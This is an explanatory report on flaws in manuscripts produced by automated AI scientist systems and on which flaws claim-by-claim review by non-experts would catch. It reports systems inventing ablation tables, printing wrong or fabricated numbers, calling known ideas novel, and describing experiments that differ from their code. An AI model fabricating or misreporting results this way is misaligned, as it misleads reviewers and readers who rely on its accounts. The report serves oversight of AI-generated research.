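# Flaws in papers by automated AI scientist systems, and which of them claim-by-claim review by non-experts would catch

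## What AI scientist systems are and how claim-by-claim review would work

An AI scientist system is software that runs a research project and writes the paper with little or no human help. It is built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, which generate text and computer code. A person supplies a question or a broad topic, and the system proposes an idea, codes and runs the experiments, and writes a manuscript in the style of a scientific conference paper. The best-known systems work on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because experiments in that field can be run entirely on a computer.

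Outside researchers who examined papers by AI scientist systems in 2025 and 2026 found failed experiments, numbers that did not match the records, conclusions stronger than the evidence, and known ideas presented as new. Few experts can find such faults, and there are many papers to check. One possible remedy is claim-by-claim review, in which a paper is split into small claims, a different person checks each claim against its evidence, and the verdicts are combined. Far more people could do the checking if it required no research experience in the field. Whether they would find the same faults depends on where the faults are, which depends on how the systems work.

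### From idea to finished paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described the first system to cover every step from idea to manuscript. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with university researchers in Britain and Canada. The system starts from a template, a small working program that people supply. One template trains a small language model on Shakespeare's works in a few minutes.

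The system then generates about fifty research ideas per run, each with an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interest, feasibility and novelty. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea that looks too similar to existing work. Each model thus assesses the novelty of its own ideas. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models that Lu and colleagues tried, classified 49 of its 51 ideas as novel.

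Aider, a coding assistant that also runs on a language model, then edits the template to carry out the plan. If a program crashes or runs too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which can retry up to four times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes like those in a lab journal and plans the next experiment, for at most five rounds. It also writes the code for the figures.

Aider writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section, using the notes and figures. It is told to use only real results and real citations. It searches for related work in up to twenty rounds, then revises the draft to cut repetition. Because Aider works from the notes, an error in them can reach the paper even when the original result file is correct.

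The last step is self-review, in which a program built on GPT-4o scores the text of the finished paper by the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2022. It reached a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The program's score measures agreement with conference decisions, not how many errors it finds, and the program doesn't see the code or the result files. A complete paper cost less than $15 to produce.

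Sakana has since built two successors. The AI Scientist-v2, from 2025, needs no human-written template and searches a branching tree of experiments (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). In October 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presented the second, which runs several coding agents in parallel, checks each stage against a rubric, and delivers the manuscript with a map from its claims to their sources. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reported that a system from Google beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems.

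### The parts of a machine-learning experiment

For example, a hypothetical paper might describe a program that identifies bird species in photographs. The program learns from the training data, which are photographs labeled with the correct species. Its makers compare variants and settings on a separate set of photographs, the validation data, and keep whatever works best. They use a third set, the test data, only at the end, to measure the score reported in the paper.

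The third set is needed because picking the variant with the best score inflates that score. Suppose that twenty variants all name the right species 81% of the time, and that chance shifts each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the twenty will on average score almost 83% on the validation data, although it is no better than the other nineteen. On fresh test data, its score would drop back to about 81%. Post-hoc selection is the flaw of reporting the best result from many variants without allowing for the choice. Lange and colleagues' system partly guards against this with an automated judge, which checks that the program ranking candidates during the search uses different data from the program scoring the winner afterwards.

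A metric is a rule for measuring performance as a number. For the bird program, it could be accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right. A baseline is an existing method that a new one is compared against. An accuracy of 84% means little unless the reader also knows the baseline's accuracy, say 81%, on the same photographs and with its settings tuned just as carefully.

For example, one paper from Sakana's first system tested a new design for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The baseline was the unmodified network from the template. The metric was an estimate of KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points is from the true one, so lower is better. On a set of points in the shape of a dinosaur, the new design reduced the estimate by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. On another set, the estimate rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but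 the system reported this as a 3.3% improvement.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the model's starting values and the order of the examples. The random seed is a number that fixes those choices, so results should be nearly the same when the seed is reused and will differ somewhat when it changes. An average gain of three points over five seeds, with a small spread, is much better evidence than the same gain with one seed, which may be luck.

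As a program runs, it writes its settings, scores and error messages to a file called a log. An outsider can use the log to check the numbers printed in a paper against what the computer produced. Lu and colleagues did that for the diffusion paper, and the main results matched. However, a number that appears in the result files can still be misattributed, meaning that it belongs to a different experiment, metric or run from the one the paper names.

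### Why non-experts, and why one claim at a time

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions to its main track in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. More than 20,000 reviewers worked on the 2025 submissions, which is about one per paper, and each paper needs several reviews. Automated research adds to this load in large batches. In October 2026 OpenAI put 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts into one public repository. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) notes that this is more than human referees can read in any reasonable time.

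Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, traces the problem to AI making papers easier to write without making them easier to check to the same degree. A plausible paper used to take expertise, labor and time, and that requirement alone kept many weak papers out. Ma argues that much of the effort of checking goes into rebuilding the argument from the prose. Every new reader has to find the claims, locate the evidence for each and recover unstated assumptions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) has a similar diagnosis and recommends linking each main claim to the exact evidence for it.

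Researchers who write and debug their own experiments learn which results look too good and which settings matter. People who mostly supervise AI-run research get less of that practice, and may in time lose the ability to judge a whole paper. This is a conjecture, but judging a whole paper clearly depends on such experience. Lu and colleagues, who had published on diffusion models themselves, wrote that it took some domain knowledge to identify the real shortcomings of the paper on that subject. Their automated reviewer found only some of them. Non-experts lack that knowledge too, so breaking a paper into small claims helps them only if they can check the claims without it.

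The idea of dividing a hard judgment among people who each see a small part of it comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. In an early statement of the idea, published in January 2016, alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a person who answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to help them. Any question can then be divided into smaller ones, and those can be divided again.

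The nonprofit research group Ought worked on this idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture. It also offers a thought experiment in which a person with fifteen minutes and a computer can delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can delegate to another 100. Together they may be able to answer far harder questions than the person could alone, even though none of them works for more than fifteen minutes.

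Ought mainly wanted such small steps as material for training AI, but by 2020 it was also testing them as a way to judge arguments. In an experiment by Ought (2020), experts made a claim about a film review and backed it with subclaims and quotations, and each judge saw only one step of the argument. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link". The long-term aim was to let judges with no knowledge of a field spot-check complex arguments by its experts. By 2018, Ought had also recognized that a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook would be a hard case. A reader solves such a problem with concepts built up over many earlier exercises, and it is unclear how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each could replace those concepts.

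Mathematics nonetheless offers the best precedent. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Ma points to a tool that splits a long theorem into a graph of smaller statements. Many contributors, including non-experts, can safely work on separate pieces because Lean checks whether each one is proved. Empirical research has no equivalent automatic check. Ma proposes similar graphs of claims, evidence and assumptions for it, but calls the saving in checkers' effort a hypothesis that still needs testing, and leaves out judgments of novelty and significance. Zong and Zhang's plan for dividing up verification also includes checking single claims, but would assign that work to researchers.

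### The hypothetical review

A review by non-experts can combine these pieces, starting with a person or program listing the paper's claims. The list can follow the rules of *FactReview* (2026), a design for AI-assisted peer review, which keeps the claims that affect the paper's contribution or the validity of its findings, merges repetitions, preserves any conditions on a claim, and splits a statement if its parts need different evidence. For example, "Our method is more accurate and trains faster" becomes two claims, because one needs test scores and the other needs timings. The list then stays fixed, as in Eigner and colleagues' checking scheme, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with an easier one.

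Each claim and its evidence go to one non-expert reviewer, who can read tables, logs and simple code but has no research experience in the paper's field. The reviewer has about fifteen minutes and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". Without the third answer, reviewers would have to guess when a claim is ambiguous or evidence is missing.

The answers combine by Ought's weakest-link rule, so one "contradicted" is enough to flag the paper. A "cannot tell" leaves the claim open. Checking a paper with forty claims takes ten hours, spread over forty people. If each person wrongly objects to a sound claim 2% of the time, a paper with no faults still has a 55% chance of at least one flag, so a flag can only mean that the paper needs a second look.

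In a paper-only review, the checker sees only the paper, while a full-record review adds the code, logs and result files linked to the claim. These files make a large difference for AI-written papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 such papers and found fictional descriptions of methods and scores on the wrong scale, which reviewers cannot detect by evaluating only the surface presentation. A full-record review requires someone to link each claim to the right files, which is tedious by hand, but the claim-to-source maps of Sakana's newest system would supply some of these links.

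None of the main evaluations from 2025 and 2026 had non-experts review AI scientist systems' papers claim by claim. Any verdict on whether non-experts would have caught a particular fault is therefore an inference from how the fault appeared in the paper or files, and from separate experiments in which people checked isolated claims. These inferences probably overestimate what non-experts would catch, since a fault looks easy to find once somebody has pointed it out. For the same reason, a fault counts as caught only if the checker could say what is wrong, such as a mismatch or a missing file. Answering "cannot tell" does not count, because a checker who did not understand the material would say that about sound claims too.

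Four verdicts cover the possibilities, and the bird paper can supply an invented example of each.

*Caught from the paper* means that a non-expert could find the fault in a paper-only review. For example, according to the abstract, the new program beats the baseline on all five collections of photographs, but in the results table it loses on one of them. To notice this, the checker needs only the sentence in the abstract, the table and the knowledge that higher accuracy is better.

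*Caught from the record* applies to a fault that a non-expert could find only in a full-record review. For example, the paper gives 84% as the accuracy on the test data, but in the result file 84% is the validation score and the test score is 79%. A reviewer could not detect this misattributed number from the paper alone.

*Missed for want of expertise* applies to a fault within a single claim that only someone who knows the field would recognize. Suppose a paper includes the claim that its baseline was trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate sets how far the program adjusts itself after each batch of examples. The checker finds 0.1 in the code and answers "supported". A specialist would know that this network needs a rate near 0.001, so the comparison was unfair to the baseline.

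*Missed because no claim covers it* applies to a fault in what the paper omits or in how its parts fit together. The system trained twenty variants of the bird program and wrote about the best one, reporting its true score and describing it accurately. Every claim matches its evidence, but none would lead a checker to the other nineteen logs. A fault can also lie in how the listed claims combine. Ma's example is the argument with three premises: the effort a paper required once filtered out weak ones, writing now takes little effort, and checking still takes a lot. The premises support the conclusion only together, so three checkers could each approve one without anyone judging whether the conclusion follows.

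## Seven manuscripts from Sakana's AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) carried out the first thorough outside evaluation of an AI scientist system. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, they ran Sakana's original program on a subject they knew well, obtained seven manuscripts and examined the code and results behind them. They posted the study in February 2025, and it later appeared in SIGIR Forum, a periodical for researchers who work on search and recommendation. Beel and Baumgart had helped develop the method described in one of the manuscripts, so they could say precisely where that manuscript went wrong.

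### Twelve ideas, seven manuscripts

The subject was recommender systems that use less energy. A recommender system predicts what people will like, such as films, from their past ratings. Beel and colleagues first spent about 15 hours writing a template for Sakana's system to edit. The template uses matrix factorization, which gives each user and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The program learns those numbers by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each based on one or a few ratings.

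The experiment used MovieLens 100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. It measured error as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical gap in stars between a predicted and an actual rating, so lower is better. One of OpenAI's language models generated the ideas, code and text.

The user also has to provide a few ideas as examples. Beel and colleagues gave two, neither entirely new: adapting the learning rate during training, and e-fold cross-validation, a way to test a model with less computation. The system added ten more, including storing the model's numbers at lower precision, stopping the training early, and micro-batching, which updates the model after small groups of ratings.

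Seven of the twelve experiments ran to the end, and each led to a manuscript of six to eight pages. The other five failed because of coding errors, often after the system had cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Failed experiments can't mislead reviewers because they produce no paper. Reviewers see only the experiments that ran to the end, which may not have tested the right thing.

The system added little code after its first attempt. The original experiment had 6,260 characters of code. Aider added an average of 529 characters, or 8%, in the first round of editing, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. The language model cost $42 in total, or $6 per manuscript. The human work took about 25 hours, not counting installation.

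### Why the novelty check passed every idea

The language model checks whether an idea is new by sending up to ten queries to Semantic Scholar. Each query returns up to ten results, with the title, authors, venue, year, citation count and abstract of each. If the model finds no clear match, the idea counts as novel.

All twelve ideas passed the novelty check, including the two that Beel and colleagues knew were not new when they chose them. Two of the system's own ideas, micro-batching and a hybrid form of matrix factorization, were also well-established techniques. The check had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, but it is lenient. In three larger runs by Lu and colleagues with GPT-4o, 41 of 51, 44 of 52 and 51 of 51 ideas passed.

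Part of the problem is that the system by default treats a failure to find a paper as evidence that none exists. Beel and colleagues think the likely cause is that the system matches keywords without working out what the papers it finds have in common with the idea. A technique can have several names, and the article they cite to show that micro-batching is old has "mini-batching" in its title, so a query in the system's own wording could easily miss it. Differences in naming cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Semantic Scholar also held papers with "e-fold cross-validation" in their titles.

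Claims that a method is new are also hard to check in claim-by-claim review. The evidence against such a claim is in other people's papers, not in the manuscript, code or logs, so checkers without expertise will miss the fault unless they happen to know the earlier work. Letting them search the literature would help when the earlier work uses the same name for the method. It would help less with micro-batching, where they must realize that two names refer to one technique.

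### Wrong numbers and unfinished pages

Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, including both performance scores and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Sakana's developers had originally instructed the system always to include ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of them. The developers therefore required real results in later instructions, but the count from Siegen suggests that this did not solve the problem.

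Non-experts would catch most faults of this kind by checking the paper against the record. They can see that a score in the paper differs from the one in the result file without knowing what the score means. Some wrong numbers may also contradict others in the same manuscript, so the paper alone would be enough to catch them, but the published total doesn't separate these from the rest.

Four manuscripts also had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated passages, or a section consisting of the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Anyone would notice these, so they count as caught from the paper. But a placeholder makes no claim, so a checker who receives one claim at a time would never see it. The person who lists the claims would have to report it.

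The seven manuscripts had a median of five references, with a range of two to nine, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. All seven had poor related-work sections, which often cited irrelevant papers. A non-expert could count the references, but claim-by-claim review would miss a short list because it does not make any particular claim false. A simple checklist for the whole paper would work better.

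The system's own automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. Its reviews usually criticized the research for relying on one small dataset. This was accurate, but Beel and colleagues had chosen that setup. The reviewer overlooked the repeated text, missing sections and flawed results. It also cannot interpret figures or tables.

Beel and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on ten papers by humans, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine, and the one it accepted was one the human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are a small sample, but a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will also reject bad papers, so its correct rejections of the seven manuscripts are little evidence that it can tell good papers from bad.

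The evaluation by Beel and colleagues also has small errors. They report that the nine rejected papers included four that humans had accepted, but their other figures imply five. Their abstract gives 8% as the amount of code added in each round of editing, but their table shows 8% for the first round and much less for later ones. Neither error affects the conclusions, and a non-expert could catch both from the paper, so claim-by-claim review would flag careful human work too. They did not audit any human papers in the same way, so we don't know how much worse four in seven is than the rate among, say, student projects.

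### The e-fold manuscript, claim by claim

E-fold cross-validation is a variant of k-fold cross-validation, a standard procedure. To estimate how well a recommender system predicts ratings, a researcher splits the data into k equal parts, or folds. The researcher trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The estimate is the average of the k scores. Researchers commonly use ten folds, which takes about ten times as much energy as a single run.

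The e-fold version stops as soon as more folds seem unlikely to change the estimate much. Baumgart, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024), in *e-Fold Cross-Validation for Recommender-System Evaluation*, turned this idea into a rule. After each fold, the program calculates the average score so far and a confidence interval, which is a range that probably contains the true average. Let c_n be the width of that range after n folds. The program stops when

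|c_(n−1) − c_n| ≤ α / c_n,

in other words, when the latest fold has barely changed the width. The user chooses α, with larger values saving more energy and smaller ones giving more accurate estimates. Baumgart and colleagues simulated the rule with five algorithms on six datasets. On average it stopped after 4.15 folds, so it needed only 41.5% of the energy of ten folds, and its scores differed from the ten-fold scores by 1.81%.

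Evaluating a model on fewer folds does not improve the model. The e-fold score may be slightly better or worse than the ten-fold score by chance. At best, the method gives the same score for less energy.

Sakana's system received a short description of e-fold cross-validation and set out to test it with e set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. Because of a coding error, e stayed at 2. Aider added 818 characters to the code in the first round, and the code's length did not change in the remaining four, so the system apparently never noticed the error. It also failed to re-run k-fold cross-validation as the baseline. The results nonetheless made e-fold cross-validation look superior, and the manuscript cited none of the existing papers on it.

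This account implies at least four claims that could go to separate checkers.

*The experiment compared four values of e.* In a paper-only review, the checker would see a description of four settings and probably approve the claim, though a results table with the same score four times might arouse suspicion. In a full-record review, the checker would look up e in the code or the logs and find that it was 2 every time. That takes no knowledge of cross-validation and there is little new code to read, so the checker would catch this fault.

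*The baseline is k-fold cross-validation.* The program that Beel and colleagues supplied used one fixed division of the data, so a k-fold score needed a separate run. A checker who asked for the log of that run would find either nothing or the log of a program that does not split the data into folds. This fault also counts as caught from the record, but with less certainty. If someone had linked the claim to an old result file containing the right number, a hurried checker might only compare the two numbers.

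A non-expert checker would mark the claim that e-fold cross-validation performs better than k-fold as "supported", because the table shows a better score for e-fold. To object, the checker would need the expertise to know that both procedures estimate the same quantity and that neither can improve it. Reading the logs would not help, because the scores in them may be genuine. This is the worst of the four faults, because it makes the paper's main conclusion meaningless.

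*The method is new.* Under the rules of either review, this fault also counts as missed for lack of expertise. It's a borderline case, because a search for the method's name would have been enough to find the fault. The search would have turned up the paper by Baumgart and colleagues and *From Theory to Practice* (Mahlich, Vente and Beel, 2024), which has "e-Fold Cross-Validation" in its subtitle.

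A paper-only review would therefore probably let the manuscript through, while a full-record review would flag it, but only for a programming error and a missing run. If the system corrected both problems and submitted a new version, every number would match its file, and chance could again put e-fold slightly ahead. The same checkers could then approve a paper whose central conclusion is still impossible.

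Catching the two faults found from the record also depends on how good the record is. Lu and colleagues designed the system to keep copies of all files from each run, so the faulty code could be found. However, Beel and colleagues report that Aider often doesn't document its changes, which makes it hard to trace how an experiment evolved. They call for the prompts, intermediate code and abandoned runs of AI scientist systems to be published. Beel, Gipp and colleagues (2025) repeated that call eight months later in *From AutoRecSys to AutoRecLab*. Records of abandoned runs would also help to expose post-hoc selection.

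### A saving of one second

Another of the seven manuscripts presented a learning algorithm as energy-efficient. The evidence was a better RMSE and a reduction in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use went up.

The numbers may all be accurate, in which case a checker who only compared them with the logs would approve each one. The flaw is in the conclusion drawn from them. A difference of one second out of 116 is less than 1%, and the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. The manuscript did not discuss whether the difference was more than chance, or what the extra memory meant for efficiency. None of the seven manuscripts gave confidence intervals or significance tests.

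A non-expert could see most of this. If the claim is "the algorithm is energy-efficient" and the evidence is a table with these figures, the checker needs only everyday judgment to object that the saving is tiny and that another figure has worsened. The overstated conclusion therefore counts as caught from the paper, provided that the person who lists the claims includes the conclusion itself. If the list contained only "training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds", the checker would miss the fault because no claim would cover it.

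Beel and colleagues also objected that the manuscript did not explain why accuracy improved, when a method designed to save energy would normally reduce it. A non-expert would probably miss this omission, because seeing the need for an explanation takes expertise. The objection is weaker than the one to the e-fold result, because a faster method can be more accurate, for example if shorter training stops a model from memorizing its training data.

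### What two bachelor's students noticed

Baumgart was a bachelor's student with basic knowledge of machine learning when he ran the experiments for the evaluation. Operating an AI scientist system therefore evidently takes little expertise, but this doesn't show that non-experts can find the faults in what it writes. Baumgart was the first author of the 2024 paper on e-fold cross-validation, which made him one of the people best qualified to review the manuscript on that method. He also worked with two experienced researchers, and the study does not report who found which fault.

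A replication from July 2025 comes closer to showing what a non-expert sees. It was a project in a bachelor's course that Beel helped to run, according to a summary by the University of Siegen (2025). The student, Artur Papoyan, used the same dataset, a similar starting program and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Papoyan reports in *AI Scientist in Practice* that three of eight experiments failed and five led to manuscripts. The system labeled four of five known ideas as novel. The manuscripts had a median of four references, none published after 2019.

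Papoyan read all five manuscripts in full. He noticed empty frames with file names in place of plots, unjustified settings, a lack of statistical tests, and an irrelevant citation of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. He also recognized all five ideas as old from general knowledge of machine learning, without a systematic search. One idea was to vary the batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each update. Someone who has taken an introductory course could tell that this is not new, but the course would not cover a workshop paper from the previous year. Whether such a reader would catch a false claim of novelty therefore depends on how well known the earlier work is.

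Papoyan was less skeptical about the results. One manuscript reported that a new rule for stopping training early saved time and energy and also reduced prediction errors. He presents this as a success and calls the idea "simple but effective". He concludes from all five papers that the new methods can "save time, reduce energy use, improve accuracy or sometimes all at once". This combination had made Beel and colleagues suspicious. Papoyan accepted a pattern that experienced researchers had wanted explained, although the results may be correct and he did not necessarily overlook an error.

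Papoyan also compared the numbers in the abstracts with those in the tables, and he mentions none that were wrong. These five manuscripts may have had fewer wrong numbers than the earlier seven, but his comparison would miss a number that was wrong in both the abstract and the table. The logs were available, but he does not mention checking the manuscripts against them.

One student reading five manuscripts is weak evidence. Papoyan had also read the earlier evaluation, so he knew what kinds of faults to look for. He read whole papers, whereas a claim-by-claim reviewer would see only fragments.

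### Sakana's position and later systems

The evaluation covered one field, one dataset, one starting program and one language model from 2024. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow setup may limit how far their findings generalize. They also consider the system a major advance and compare its output to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline".

Sakana's developers had published many of the same criticisms. Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that the system may implement an idea incorrectly in ways that are hard to catch, and said people should check the code by hand before trusting the results. They also reported that it has trouble comparing the size of two numbers, and that when it changes a metric, it sometimes compares the new result with the baseline without accounting for the change. They advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising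 ideas. In 2025, after other researchers had found uncited overlaps with earlier work, the team told *Nature* that many of these were omissions that human authors also commonly make.

In 2026, Sakana AI still listed naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's limitations. It also reported that newer language models produce better papers, but it measured that improvement with its own automated reviewer. The 2024 reviewer had missed the most serious faults in the Siegen manuscripts, and a higher score from such a reviewer might reflect better writing more than better experiments.

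Independent results for the second version, AI Scientist-v2, are mixed. One of its papers passed human peer review at a workshop, but the audit in *ScientistOne* could reproduce the reported score in only five of twelve papers.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) compared both versions of Sakana's AI Scientist with four rival systems. The researchers gave each system information, such as a title and abstract or a research question, from each of eight award-winning papers at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. Three automated reviewers assessed the other 37, and ten passed. Five of those came from Agent Laboratory, and none came from either version of AI Scientist. *MLReplicate* attributes AI Scientist-v2's failure mainly to weak writing.

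Researchers with at least graduate-level experience in machine learning then reviewed the ten successful papers, with three reviews for each. They knew that AI had written them. Most of their ratings were between borderline reject and reject, and 59% of the reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Many of the faults resembled those from Siegen, and a non-expert could have caught several of them from the paper:

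- One manuscript still had placeholders where the names of the dataset and metrics belonged.
- Some contained duplicate tables or referred to content that did not exist.
- One gave contradictory figures for how much faster its method was. Checkers would catch this only if the same person saw both figures.

Catching other faults would take more than the paper or more than everyday knowledge. One manuscript described a software module that was missing from the code, which a non-expert with access to the record would catch. Another manuscript tried to maximize a score meant to measure scientific novelty, but the score had no clear definition. A non-expert would probably accept such a score if it had a technical name, and so miss the fault.

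These results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because most of the systems tested ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. Gaddipati and colleagues repaired formatting, citations and figures before the reviews, so the original manuscripts had more structural faults than the reviewers saw. They also judged the manuscripts without verifying the experiments.

CycleResearcher, one of the rival systems, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental result in them is invented. Yet only 33% of the expert reviews of its papers reported fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share of the four systems whose papers reached the human reviewers. For Agent Laboratory, which does run experiments, the share was 59%. Experts who read only the paper evidently have trouble recognizing well-written fabrications. A non-expert who asked for the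 experiment log would have learned that none existed.

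## The AI-written workshop paper and the faults its own developers found

The AI Scientist-v2 paper that passed human peer review allows a direct comparison between reading a paper and reading its code. The reviewers saw only the manuscript, while the system's developers also checked the code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) prints the developers' notes beside two of the reviews. The developers did this audit themselves and had an interest in a good result.

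### Thirty-seven manuscripts and one success

The workshop took place at ICLR in 2025 and invited papers on ideas in deep learning that had not worked. Its organizers let Sakana enter three AI-written papers among 43 submissions, and told reviewers that some papers might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether such papers should be published. The organizers never made a final decision, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory still have rejected the paper. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

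Nobody edited the submitted papers, but the developers chose which ones to submit. According to the 2026 *Nature* paper by Yamada and colleagues, the successful paper began as one of 25 ideas. The system ran the experiments for that idea eight times and wrote 24 manuscripts about it, from which the developers picked one. They picked the three submissions from 37 manuscripts in total. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the draft had broken citations or missing figures. The submitted papers should therefore have had fewer obvious faults than the system's usual output. But the screening was not strict, and one of the two rejected papers still had question marks in place of citations. A reviewer called that paper unfinished.

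### What the paper claimed

The paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained a network to work out short sums such as 3+4 or 7*2. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. The system's idea was to penalize large changes in this memory from one symbol to the next:

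penalty = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖²

Here T is the number of symbols, h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Training then minimizes the network's error plus the penalty times a chosen weight. The system's hypothesis was that the penalty would help the network with arithmetic problems it had not seen, but the paper reports that it didn't. The network got about 84% of the test problems right without the penalty, and increasing the penalty's weight either made no difference or lowered the score.

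### Test sums that were also training sums

The paper describes its test data as "200 expressions not seen during training". To check this, Yamada and colleagues ran the system's data generator ten times. On average, about 57% of the test set was also in the training set. The generator had drawn both sets at random from the same small pool without removing duplicates.

The real overlap between the training and test data was probably close to total. In the printed code, every expression is two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator between them. If the operator can be one of two, as in the developers' check, only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions are possible. The training set is 1,000 random draws from those 162, so the chance that it lacks any particular expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%. The 57% figure comes from counting each different expression only once, since 200 draws from a pool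 of 162 contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200. Even with all four operators, about 95% of the test sums would be in the training data.

The overlap is the most serious fault in the paper. A test with almost no new combinations can't show whether the penalty helps with them, so even the negative result is unsupported. Yamada and colleagues wrote that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results, but still considered the paper technically sound.

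A non-expert would catch the fault from the record. The claim is specific, and if the files include the two lists of expressions, the checker only has to look up a few test sums in the training list. The fault is harder to find with the code alone, because the checker has to think of counting the possible expressions. The claim would pass a review of the paper alone, because the paper never states that all expressions have just two numbers and even mentions nested ones. One workshop reviewer believed that the expressions varied in length.

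### A penalty on the wrong part of the network

The code applies the penalty to the embeddings, not the hidden state. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it. The embedding of 3 is the same in every sum, so the penalty pushes the embeddings of 3, + and 4 toward each other. If it succeeded completely, the network could not distinguish the symbols. This is a different experiment from the one the paper describes, but Yamada and colleagues treated the mismatch mainly as unclear wording. A workshop reviewer's summary repeated the paper's description.

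Non-experts would probably miss this even with the code in front of them. The program computes the embeddings and stores them under the name "hidden_states", so a checker who looks for hidden states will find that name in the line that calculates the penalty and answer "supported". Someone who knows how an LSTM works would see that the values come from the wrong layer.

The idea is doubtful even as the paper describes it. In Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), a language-model researcher pointed out that a hidden state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly. Such a state would carry no information about the sum. The blogger scored the paper 2 out of 10, wrote that finding the flaws took about five minutes, and complained that Sakana's own review focused on minor details.

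All three workshop reviewers came close to the same objection when they asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should help, but they treated this as a gap in the writing and recommended acceptance. By 2026 the developers had moved closer to the blogger's view, and the *Nature* paper lists the missing justification as a primary weakness. A non-expert could not judge the idea and would at best answer "cannot tell", so this fault also counts as missed for lack of expertise.

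### Sentences that contradict the figures

An appendix describes a version of the network with attention, a mechanism that lets it weigh all parts of the input when it produces an answer. According to the text, this version was about as accurate as the baseline, but the figure beside it shows 100% accuracy for the attention version and clearly less for the baseline, which scored 85% when the developers reran it. A non-expert given the sentence and the figure would notice the contradiction.

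Neither of the two printed reviews mentions it. One reviewer suggested trying transformers because their attention mechanism might help, although the appendix already contained a related experiment with a perfect score. The other rated their own confidence at 2 out of 5, which means they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. The third reviewer did not respond to a request to print their review. Claim-by-claim review has an advantage over ordinary peer review here, because somebody has to look at every figure, including those in the appendix.

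Yamada and colleagues doubted the perfect score and repeated the experiment with numbers from 10 to 19. The attention version's score fell to 56% and the baseline's to 0%, so they concluded that the original task had been too easy. But there are only 100 pairs of such numbers, so if they kept 1,000 training examples, more than nine in ten test sums would again have been in the training data. The new scores would then not measure performance on unseen sums either.

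The developers' notes list many smaller faults. Most of those in the captions and text need no knowledge of the field:

| What the paper says | What the developers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A figure shows baseline accuracy reaching about 84% | The curve stops at about 40%, probably because the plot is cut off | Caught from the paper |
| A caption reports falling validation accuracy | The figure plots validation loss, which rises | Caught from the paper |
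| Larger embeddings did not consistently improve accuracy | In the figure, accuracy improves and then levels off | Caught from the paper |
| A figure compares several rates of dropout, a training technique | It shows only the best configuration | Caught from the paper |
| An appendix lists the settings used | Several differ from the code, and one listed component, ReLU, is not in the network | Caught from the record |
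| The source for the LSTM is a 2016 textbook | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997 | Missed for want of expertise |
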